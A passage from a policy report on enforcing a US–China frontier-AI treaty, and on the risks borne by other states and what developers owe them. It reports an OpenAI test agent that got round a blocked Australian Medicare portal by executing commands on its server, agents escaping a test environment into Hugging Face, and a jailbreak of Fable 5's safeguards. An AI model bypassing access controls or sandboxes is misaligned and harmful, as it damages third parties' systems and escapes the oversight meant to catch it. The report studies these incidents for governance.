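A more serious problem is that the Council would at first consist of only the United States and China and would act only when both agreed, so each could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues try to compensate by giving both governments everything the treaty's technical body learns and letting each run its own verification effort. Any party may also take Protective Actions without the Council's approval. So if one of these two leading developer states is suspected of cheating, the response depends on what the other is willing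 to do alone.

### The Security Council veto

The United Nations would not remove this obstacle, because the United States and China could each veto penalties against themselves or a friendly state. The Security Council can order all UN members to impose sanctions, or authorise them to use force, but only with nine of its 15 votes and no veto from any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France). Under the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force.

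Diplomats found one way around the veto in 2015, when Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme and the Council lifted its sanctions. If a participant complained of serious non-compliance, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore only help restore the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025, the vote failed on 19 September, and the sanctions returned at the end of that month.

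An AI treaty could copy this rule by making penalties start automatically unless the parties voted to stop them. But China and Russia declared the return of sanctions on Iran invalid, and changing the voting rule cannot force unwilling governments to impose penalties. They had also accepted the rule in 2015 for use against Iran, while an AI treaty would require Washington and Beijing to accept it for use against themselves. Thirty days would also be slow, since the 10,000 missing chips could reach even a cap of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days.

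### Sanctions and cut-offs

Governments can impose sanctions without the UN and announce them within a day, but the effects may take years. North Korea has been under UN sanctions since its first nuclear test in 2006 and has kept its weapons. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions. Sanctions on the United States or China would also badly hurt the countries imposing them, so the threat is less believable than it would be against a small economy.

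Withholding chips is a more precise penalty, but it mainly limits growth in computing power. A state with a million H100s would still have nearly all of them a year into an embargo, because few chips fail in that time. An embargo therefore works better against a state that is still gathering chips than against one that stocked up before it cheated. Existing US export controls have also left Washington with less to withhold from China, although it could stop the sales it now licenses. If the United States were the violator, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could in theory deny it chips, memory and lithography machines, but this is hard to imagine because they depend on American military protection.

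Cloud companies can cut off a customer almost immediately. That would be a strong penalty for a country that rents its computing power, but a government planning to cheat would avoid renting from its rivals.

Parties can also suspend a violator's benefits under the treaty. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets parties suspend a country's rights on matters such as trade and technology transfer. An AI treaty could suspend a country's right to import chips or its share in joint research. The severity of this penalty depends on how much the treaty offered the country.

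The most believable penalty between the United States and China is for the injured state to stop complying too. That state needs nobody's vote to do so, and it gains something by doing it. International law allows a state to suspend or end a two-party treaty after a serious breach by the other side. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, alleging American violations. But if both countries resumed frontier training, everyone else would face the danger the treaty was meant to prevent. A milder rule might let the injured state carry out one training run the same size as the violator's while the cap otherwise stayed in force, though even that could produce a second dangerous model.

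### Chips that need several keys

Chip locks could make the response quicker. Suppose every AI chip needs a new digital licence each month and stops working without one. If n states hold keys and each licence needs k signatures, the number of states that have to refuse in order to switch the chips off is

n − k + 1

If the United States and China hold the only keys and both must sign, either can stop the other's chips by refusing. If there are five key-holders and four must sign, it takes two refusals to stop the chips.

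Refusing to renew a licence needs no Security Council resolution and destroys nothing, but it takes effect only when the current licence expires. If a state renewed a 30-day licence just before the others discovered the violation, 10,000 H100s could still perform about 10^25 FLOP before it expired. A weekly licence would reduce that to 2.4 × 10^24, but a short dispute or a technical failure could then shut down services that hospitals and banks rely on.

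The same speed makes the locks dangerous, because in a crisis over Taiwan one side could switch off computers that the other needed for its economy or defence. A larger group of key-holders reduces this risk but brings back the problem of alliances. China would have little reason to trust four other key-holders if three were American allies, and the United States would object if three were Chinese allies.

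Petrie and colleagues leave open who would control such a lock, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. This choice matters as much as the engineering. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues mentions remote deactivation by the Executive Council, but because the Council needs consensus, a leading developer state could veto the shutdown of its own chips. In their notes, they suggest alternatives that avoid this veto, including kill switches that would let either country permanently disable the other's clusters, but they leave these out of the treaty text.

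Koopmanschap and Barten found kill switches in four of the eight proposals they compared. None of these switches could work until chips were secure enough to resist the state that holds them, and a switch can't disable hidden chips that were never fitted with one.

### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states can already deter each other without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which no nuclear power dares attack another because it would be destroyed in return. A state that tried to dominate the world through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might secretly spoil a training run, attack its computers or, in extreme cases, bomb the data centre. They would have a motive because the resulting AI would endanger them whether or not the state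 could control it.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this could be stable if governments explained in advance which actions would trigger which response, built data centres far from cities and let others see enough of what happened inside.

One important weakness in the comparison with nuclear weapons is that a nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the AI project succeeds. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, therefore say that stability would require each side to have enough visibility into the other's work and enough ability to disrupt it. A government that hid its training in small, scattered sites would deny its rivals both.

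Mild sabotage may also achieve little. Developers save checkpoints, so crashing a run loses only the work done since the last one. Causing a delay of months would require spoiling the model undetected or destroying many chips. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks fail. That would leave only the threat of missile strikes, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable.

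Iran shows how the milder measures can lead to the extreme ones. In 2010 a cyberweapon called Stuxnet, reportedly the work of the United States and Israel, destroyed many of the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. The programme continued, and in June 2025 both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which Iran did not, so each has far more reason to doubt that the other would carry out a threat to attack, and far more to fear if it did.

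Scher and colleagues propose rules for similar threats. A party could take Protective Actions on "credible evidence" that someone was trying to develop superintelligence, normally only after measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. It would have to publish its targets and the conditions for stopping, avoid unnecessary harm to civilians, and not use the operation to take territory or change a government. Other parties would promise not to retaliate. They argue that a clear threat deters better than an unspoken one and that written limits make abuse less likely.

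However, the draft presumes that any unauthorised AI development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. A training run slightly above 10^24 FLOP could therefore become grounds for an attack, even though the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already used about three times that much compute. An attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but the attacker would judge this first. The Council would review that judgement afterwards, again by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

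The draft's legal argument is also doubtful. It relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Lawyers disagree about whether the article covers even an imminent attack, and training a model is a much weaker case for self-defence.

### States that stay out

Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next-closest developer would catch up within a couple of years. Their draft agreement therefore denies AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-parties by default. Even ordinary chips would need approval if they were made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, as many chips in phones and cars are. Non-parties could still rent monitored computing power in member countries, though the draft's notes say members could end this too.

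The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging precedent. Its parties had to stop importing the main ozone-destroying chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. By 2009 every UN member had joined. The trade limits were one reason, because staying out became less attractive as more of the market closed. Poorer countries also received money, and industry developed substitutes.

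AI chips are even easier to withhold than those chemicals, because so few companies make them. The limits would work less well against a non-party with large stocks of chips or its own chip factories. They would also work less well against one that expected a decisive advantage over other countries, which refrigerants could not offer, from being the only country still developing frontier AI.

Most non-parties would pose no such threat. The Montreal Protocol lets its members trade with a non-party that can show it keeps to the limits, and an AI treaty could do the same. That would help countries that accept inspections but object to a Council run by Washington and Beijing. Taiwan may need a special arrangement because China would oppose its membership. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA, although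 it does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

### Leaving with notice

A state can also try to withdraw from the treaty legally. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed earlier treaties and found that none had criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most have rules for how a single state may leave, often by citing "extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests. The table compares some of these treaties' notice periods with those in the two AI proposals.

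| Agreement | Notice | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934 and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | North Korea in 1993 and 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | None |
| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | 1 year | The United States, twice |
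| Draft by Scher and colleagues | 12 months | – |
| Finke's recommendation | 4 months | – |

North Korea shows both the value and the limits of a notice period. In 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT, but after talks with the United States it suspended the decision one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. In January 2003 it claimed that it had only that one day of notice left to serve, and declared itself out. Many members still do not recognise the withdrawal. The Security Council imposed sanctions in October 2006, after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb.

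Finke proposes that members of an AI treaty give four months' notice before withdrawing. He cites a study of 86 agreements in which roughly seven in ten notice periods were longer than that. He imagines that a state outside the treaty has acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and has started building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice at that point could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, he would omit the withdrawal clause.

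Four months is therefore an estimate of how quickly a member may need to leave. The remaining members may not be able to respond in that time, because the departing state might already have its data centres. At the ratio used earlier, a one-gigawatt site holds about a million H100s. Such a site could pass a cap of 10^25 FLOP about seven hours after the notice expired, and a cap of 10^27 FLOP after 29 days.

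A rival that had kept its own data centres and staff ready could use the four months to prepare and start training on the same day. If China were responding, it would still start at a disadvantage, since Finke puts its models about seven months behind American ones. A country that had dismantled its data centres would have to rebuild them as fast as the fastest construction on record and find the chips. Four months would be long enough to negotiate or start sanctions, but probably not for sanctions to work. Outside states could do little except prepare their defences.

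The draft by Scher and colleagues would better protect the remaining states. During its 12-month notice period, the departing state would have to disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or hand them over, so it could not resume training as soon as it left. It would remain subject to Protective Actions afterwards. A small country might accept these terms under pressure, but the United States or China would have strong reasons to ignore them and keep its chips, so each would need to be ready to respond on the day the other gave notice.

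## Who bears the risks of frontier AI without a say in its development?

Most governments would have no part in a dispute over a broken AI treaty, though whatever the violator had built could harm their citizens. About 1.76 billion of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people live in the United States and China, so nearly four in five live outside the two leading developer states. This is only a rough measure of who lacks a say, because Chinese citizens cannot vote out the officials who supervise DeepSeek and few Americans have any influence over what OpenAI trains next. But their governments can order those companies to stop, which almost no other government can do.

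### Where the models, chips and money are

The United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025 and Britain produced one. American companies also own most of the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI could trace to an owner, while Chinese owners held about 6 per cent of the world's stock. More of the chips are located in other countries than these figures suggest, because American companies also build data centres abroad. However, hosting chips gives a government limited power. Malaysia hosts chips, for example, but the United States has begun requiring a licence for every advanced chip a Malaysian company buys.

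Stanford University's AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at about $109 billion in the United States, $9 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. The sums have grown since. In mid-2026, Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that investors had valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion.

### Catastrophes that would reach everyone

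If an AI system escaped human control and tried to kill everyone, people in Nairobi and San Francisco would be in the same danger. Outside states are therefore as exposed to the worst outcomes as the developers are, and nobody has much of a defence.

Lesser catastrophes would harm some countries more than others. An engineered pathogen that caused a pandemic would spread everywhere, but it would kill more people where hospitals and vaccines are scarce. At the end of 2021, a year after rich countries began vaccinating against COVID-19, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

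The evidence is weakest for this kind of exposure because no such catastrophe has happened. Researchers have found dangerous abilities in tests, and in July OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Estimates of how likely such failures are to end in a global disaster still rest on judgement.

### Attacks and accidents that cross borders

The evidence on cyberattacks is better. A flaw in a widely used program is present in every country that uses it, and frontier models have become very good at finding flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, most of them American, early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, these organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

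Cyberattacks cross national borders, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has warned that emerging economies face a disproportionate share of the danger, Computer Weekly reports. The IMF attributes this to limited resources, weaker regulation and dependence on foreign technology, according to Channel Africa. Many countries have no national strategy or rules for cybersecurity in finance, according to FinDev Gateway (2026), which is especially concerned about small banks and mobile-money operators that serve low-income customers. In Kenya, 93 per cent of institutions surveyed by the central bank wanted official guidance on AI, and The Standard's *IMF boss warns global system not ready for AI cyber threats* reports that the bank was still finalising it.

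These findings concern preparedness. Outside states seem to face much the same attacks as others with less defence, but the findings don't show that attackers strike poor countries more often, and rich countries have more to steal. In Vanuatu, a Pacific state of some 300,000 people, a cyberattack in November 2022, before any of these models existed, disabled the government's email and websites for weeks, and officials went back to pen and paper.

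In June Anthropic extended early access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful 'Mythos' AI beyond* repeats the Financial Times' list of 14 of the countries: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, Japan, South Korea and India. None of these is in Africa or Latin America, though the unlisted countries might be. Countries without access still benefit indirectly. The new partners include Swift, which carries payment messages between banks around the world, so a repair to its systems also protects a bank in Nairobi, but not a payment app that a Kenyan company wrote itself.

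### The Medicare breach

Even a rich country with a good intelligence agency can miss an intrusion. In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, on a task to research medical spending in Australia. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent bypassed the restriction.

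It did so without a password, by making the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read some of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the information the agent saw included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

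The government took far longer to find out. The dates below come mainly from official emails and text messages in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal between about 4 and 5 am (still 18 June in California) | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident after reviewing billions of past runs | 54 |
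| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email during a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, inform the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

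OpenAI was unaware of the breach for the first 54 days, or at least had no record of it, and spent the next 29 checking the facts. The flaw stayed open throughout, and anyone else could have used it. Australia was responsible for part of the later delay. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the intrusion.

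OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more before informing anyone, and had learned that it should share even partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. By then OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The company now monitors training in real time, and KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports this let it alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

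Australia could compel very little of this. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, declined to appear, and an Australian parliamentary committee cannot force a witness to come from California. Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long' to reveal agents* reports that a taskforce would consider whether anyone had committed a crime. But the main offence of unauthorised access requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, which would be hard to prove against a company whose agent did something nobody had asked for. Mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents was only under consideration at the time of the hearing, and the government plans an AI safety law for 2027. OpenAI says it would welcome a duty to report.

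The evidence is unusually good because OpenAI admitted the breach and Australia's records confirm much of the timeline. The case shows that a frontier developer can accidentally break into a foreign government's computers and go months without telling it. The harm was small. The same agents also attacked American targets, so the case does not show that outside states suffer such accidents more often. But outside states are worse placed afterwards, since American authorities can order an American company to produce documents and witnesses.

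### Disruption of jobs and public revenue

Economic exposure follows a different pattern. IMF economists estimated in 2024 that AI could affect about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies, 40 per cent in emerging ones and 26 per cent in low-income countries. By this measure, the poorest states are less exposed than the United States. The estimate counts jobs containing tasks that AI could do or help with. It does not measure how many will disappear.

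Averages also obscure the risks to countries that depend on selling office work abroad. Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT services company, agreed in June to take 50,000 Claude licences for its staff. The licences may make those workers more productive, or may lead the company's foreign clients to decide they need fewer of those workers.

An outside state may also find it harder to compensate people who lose out from AI. If American software replaces call-centre workers in Manila, the Philippine government loses their income tax and has limited means of taxing the profits, most of which arise in the United States. All of this is a forecast, and the gains from cheap AI could exceed the losses.

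### A supplier that can withdraw access

Outside states are clearly more exposed than the developers to losing access. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June to suspend access to two of its models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

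Anthropic's account is well supported. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) and a report by Ghaffary and Eastland describe the same restrictions, based on a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Reuters and Bloomberg journalists saw. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the restrictions the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

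The reason for the order is more disputed. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic later reported that weaker models it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the order kept little from America's rivals. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but it also trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

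Access returned in stages. The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after about 19 days. On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the company was still coordinating with the government on access to Mythos 5 for foreign partners. An update the next day announced that access to both models was restored.

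India had joined the early-access programme only weeks before. An Indian security executive said in *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026) that companies would now need weeks instead of hours to repair flaws. His firm sells cyber defence, so he may have been inclined to stress the danger. Another executive said losing Fable 5 hardly mattered but losing Mythos 5 was a setback. A senior official promised to raise the matter through diplomatic channels.

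Americans and foreigners lost access to the models on the same evening, but only the US government could decide when to restore it for either group. British users were cut off even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release. A suspension can protect people abroad when a model is dangerous, but this one singled out foreign nationals, and Sobhan attributes the administration's approach to fear of misuse by military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions, which some European lawmakers called a "kill switch".

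The damage so far seems modest, because the interruption was short and other models could do most of the same work. It would have been much worse in a country whose hospitals or power grid relied on the suspended model.

### Who has a seat

In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from the first AI safety summit. Seven countries had taken part in all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States. Another 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had taken part in none.

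There seems to be no newer count of this kind. The UN has since created a dialogue on AI that all its members can join, so if a new count included it, hardly any country would be left without a seat. But the groups that handle chips and models are much smaller. Pax Silica, for instance, had no African or Latin American government among its first signatories.

Some countries have a seat in discussions of AI risk because they belong to older institutions. Anthropic was to brief the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules for the G20 economies, on the weaknesses Mythos had found. TechCentral's *Anthropic to brief financial regulators on Mythos AI risk* notes that South Africa is a member. Kenya is not a member, although a flaw in banking software would matter just as much there.

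Testing institutes are another way for countries to gain a say in frontier AI. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and India have set them up, and Australia opened one in early 2026. When governments founded an international network of such institutes in 2024, Kenya was the only African member. An institute helps only if developers share their models with it and someone consults it. Australia's institute learned of the Medicare breach nine days after OpenAI's email, shortly after a minister's aide had asked whether the institute was involved.

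### Who has leverage

A state that can withhold something developers need is in a stronger position than one that takes part in talks but has nothing to bargain with. Outside states differ widely, as four countries show.

| State | On the June list for Mythos | What it could offer or withhold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Yes | ASML's lithography machines, and a vote on EU rules | Depends on American military protection |
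| India | Yes | A very large market, many engineers and some models of its own | Lacks the chips and money to match the newest foreign models |
| Kenya | No | A small market | Regulators still preparing, while many people rely on mobile money |
| Vanuatu | No | A vote at the UN | Too few specialists to defend its own networks |

The Netherlands has the most leverage, but could hardly use it against Washington. India's leverage comes from its customers, whom developers want, but this did not protect it in June, when Anthropic halted access to new models after a US order. The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026) reports that Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, responded by urging Indian organisations to use smaller Indian and Chinese open models. Switching to Chinese models would protect India against another American order, since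 nobody can recall a downloaded copy, but India would still depend on others for the next version.

Energy and minerals give a few more states some leverage. The United Arab Emirates can supply cheap power and capital for data centres, though it too needs American licences for the chips. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines about 70 per cent of the world's cobalt and began limiting exports in 2025, which gives it some influence over prices. But most cobalt goes into batteries, and China refines most of the world's cobalt, so the country can put little direct pressure on an AI developer. Kenya and Vanuatu have even less to withhold and would need to act with many other states to have any effect.

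### Governments and the people they speak for

A government with influence may not use it the way its citizens want. Australia's government wants American AI companies to invest in the country. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports an August survey in which 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk, 17 per cent saw it as an opportunity, and most of the rest were conflicted. The survey does not show what Australians would give up to reduce the risk, and a government might reasonably think investment would make the country safer.

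Governments may also prefer to keep an incident quiet. After learning of the Medicare breach, the head of information security at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it without mutual agreement. That may have been sensible while his staff were still repairing the portal. But Australians heard about the breach two weeks after OpenAI's email, and most of the detailed timeline became public only on 23 November, because a senator asked for the documents. In a country without an active parliament or press, people might never learn that a foreign AI system had entered their government's computers.

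## What do the leading developer states owe to everyone else?

OpenAI's apology for the Medicare breach left open whether the United States itself owed Australia anything. A government might owe foreigners a say in its decisions about frontier AI, protection from the technology's dangers, or access to it. These obligations can conflict, since protecting people may mean restricting access, and consulting everyone may delay protection.

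### A vote for everyone affected

An election cannot settle who belongs in the electorate, because someone would first have to decide who may vote in it. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin examines the idea of including everyone whose interests a decision affects. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he defends that idea against the view that democracy takes existing communities as given. He argues that under that view, nobody could have called it undemocratic to deny women or the working class the vote.

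The idea appeals to people outside the leading developer states. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces it to the intuition that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because otherwise they are subject to forces they can hardly control. A failed experiment in California could kill people in Nairobi. Fung and Gray observe that a democracy built on territorial states gives outsiders no democratic way to influence decisions that profoundly affect them.

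The usual objection is that this would give everyone a vote on nearly everything, and Goodin accepts that it would. His version includes everyone who would probably be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda", and he thinks anything narrower would be incoherent. Suppose the US Congress votes on whether to allow a risky training run, and only people affected by the actual decision are entitled to vote. People in Nairobi are in danger only if the run is allowed, so Congress would have to know the result before it knew who should have voted. Limiting the vote to people affected by the items on the agenda would not solve the problem, because whoever set the agenda could already have affected people by leaving off a ban that might have protected them.

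Goodin also thinks it does no harm to include unaffected people, because they would vote at random and make no difference. This is too optimistic. Suppose a decision affects only 300,000 people, and 52 per cent of them are in favour, which gives them a lead of 12,000 votes. If five billion others toss coins, chance alone will typically give one side a lead of about

√(5 × 10^9) ≈ 71,000 votes

The affected majority would then get its way only about 57 per cent of the time.

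Catastrophic AI risk avoids this problem because it affects almost everyone, though not equally. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* discusses giving people more voting weight the more a decision affects them. It also discusses Goodin and Tanasoca's proposal to give everyone the same total voting power to spread across decisions as they like, so that someone who feared AI could save most of their votes for decisions about it. The first method would require governments to agree on how much AI affects each person, which is much of what they disagree about. The second would still need a global electorate. Goodin concedes that a global democracy may be politically impossible, and perhaps even undesirable while people have so little sympathy for strangers.

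### A vote only for those who must obey

A narrower principle gives a say only to people who must obey a decision or face a penalty. This would explain why foreigners cannot vote on a country's taxes even when those taxes hurt their exports.

The principle that people should have a say in the laws that bind them is too narrow to settle what the leading developer states owe foreigners on frontier AI. American export law binds a Malaysian company that resells Nvidia chips, so the company would have a claim to a say in that law. A Kenyan farmer does not have to obey American rules on training runs, so the principle would give her no say in whether a developer may start one that could kill her, even though the training run is the greater danger.

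A claim to be informed, consulted and given reasons is easier to defend. It needs no world electorate, and it is stronger when the possible harm is more serious. But a government can consult people without giving them any influence. *At the Tensions of South and North* (Png, 2022) describes a "paradox of participation", in which more groups take part but the same people still set the agenda and control the resources.

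### Exposing others to a small risk

Even if a government need not give foreigners a vote, it may have a duty not to endanger them. But almost everything people do puts others at some risk. Steigleder argues in *Risk and Rights* that an unlimited right not to have risks imposed on oneself would drastically restrict everyone's freedom, and that a rights-based ethics still cannot treat such risks as insignificant.

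According to the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics*, the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm must be to violate nobody's rights. Any fixed limit for a single act lets the total risk grow as the act is repeated. If a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster were acceptable for each new model, the chance of at least one disaster from 100 models would be almost 10 per cent. It therefore makes more sense to judge the whole practice of frontier development than each release.

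On one view, the practice is permissible if its total benefits exceed its total expected harm. According to *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, a 2004 paper by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, professional risk analysts often multiply the probability of a bad outcome by its severity. Adding up the results is attractive because everyone counts equally and no single person can block a cure for millions. But a large enough gain for one person can then justify any loss to another. As *Risk Ethics* points out, this view also makes no moral distinction between accepting a danger oneself and imposing it on someone else.

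Hansson starts from the premise that everyone has a moral right not to be exposed to risk. Others may override this right only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person at risk. Driving may be an example, since drivers impose similar risks on each other and all gain from being able to travel.

A hypothetical example shows where the two views differ. Suppose frontier development has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that would kill a tenth of the people in every country. Each person's yearly chance of dying from it is then 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that medicines discovered with the new models save 200,000 lives a year, nearly all of them in the United States and China.

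| Where people live | Population | Expected deaths a year | Lives saved a year | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 1.76 billion | 17,600 | 190,000 | +172,400 |
| Everywhere else | 6.54 billion | 65,400 | 10,000 | −55,400 |
| World | 8.3 billion | 83,000 | 200,000 | +117,000 |

If only the world total matters, development may go ahead. On Hansson's view it may not, because people elsewhere lose by it on average and impose no similar risk in return. If 80,000 of the saved lives were in other countries, people there would gain on average too. Sharing the benefits can therefore make an otherwise wrong risk permissible.

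Only the benefits that a new model adds should count towards justifying the risk of building it. Developers could say that they already share a great deal, since people almost everywhere can use AI to translate, study or get medical information, but people could keep those benefits if development stopped. Even if everyone gains from a new model, the arrangement may be unfair. If a developer could easily halve the danger and chose not to, the people exposed to it would have a complaint even if they benefited overall.

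Taken literally, Hansson's condition would make the whole enterprise wrong if even one hermit never benefited from AI. A workable version would require only that people in each position could reasonably expect to gain. Somebody also has to judge what counts as a gain, and it would be presumptuous for an American company to decide for Kenyans that they were getting a good deal. This is a second reason to consult them, even if they have no right to vote.

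With the other figures in the table unchanged, the two views conflict only if the yearly chance of catastrophe is between about 1 in 65,000 and about 1 in 4,000. Below that range both permit development, and above it both forbid it. Hansson stresses that people very rarely know exact probabilities outside textbook cases such as dice. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe span a far wider range than this, so much of what looks like a moral dispute about frontier AI may be a dispute about how dangerous it is.

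### From factory fumes to the climate

International law already requires states to prevent serious harm to other countries. The best-known precedent concerns a smelter at Trail, in Canada, whose fumes damaged crops and forests in the United States. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes such injury abroad, when the harm is "of serious consequence" and the evidence is "clear and convincing". The tribunal held Canada responsible even though a private company ran the smelter.

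Eight years later the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, decided a case about mines in Albanian waters that had damaged two British warships. Albania must have known about the mines but gave no warning. The Court held that no state may knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. This may be the more useful precedent for AI because its reasoning does not depend on pollution.

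The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, adopted draft articles on lawful but dangerous activities. They cover activities that risk significant harm to another country through their "physical consequences", including those with a very small chance of causing disaster. An engineered pandemic or a power failure would probably qualify, but lost jobs and stolen data probably would not. States at risk are entitled to be consulted about managing the danger, but they cannot veto the activity.

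Under these articles, the duty falls first on the state where the activity takes place. If an American company trained a dangerous model in a Malaysian data centre, Malaysia would have to take precautions, although the United States would be much better placed to supervise the company. Pemmaraju (2023), who led the Commission's work on the subject from 1997, recounts in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that developing countries raised this kind of concern during the drafting. In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide had killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Governments in India's position often had no way of knowing the risks of a multinational's activities.

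The UN General Assembly merely took note of the articles. As of July 2015, a page on the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* listed no treaty based on them, and no later one is known.

### What due diligence requires

The International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) gives the fullest recent account of the duty. The opinion is not binding, but Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) describes it as authoritative guidance on existing law. The Court explains that states must act with due diligence, which means using all the means reasonably available to them to prevent harm, but they do not have to guarantee that none occurs. The more likely and serious the harm, the more they have to do.

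The opinion deals only with the environment, so the last column below is an analogy and not something the Court has decided.

| Part of due diligence | What the Court expects | Possible equivalent for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and enforcement | Laws that cover private companies, and active supervision | Licences, inspections and a legal duty to report incidents |
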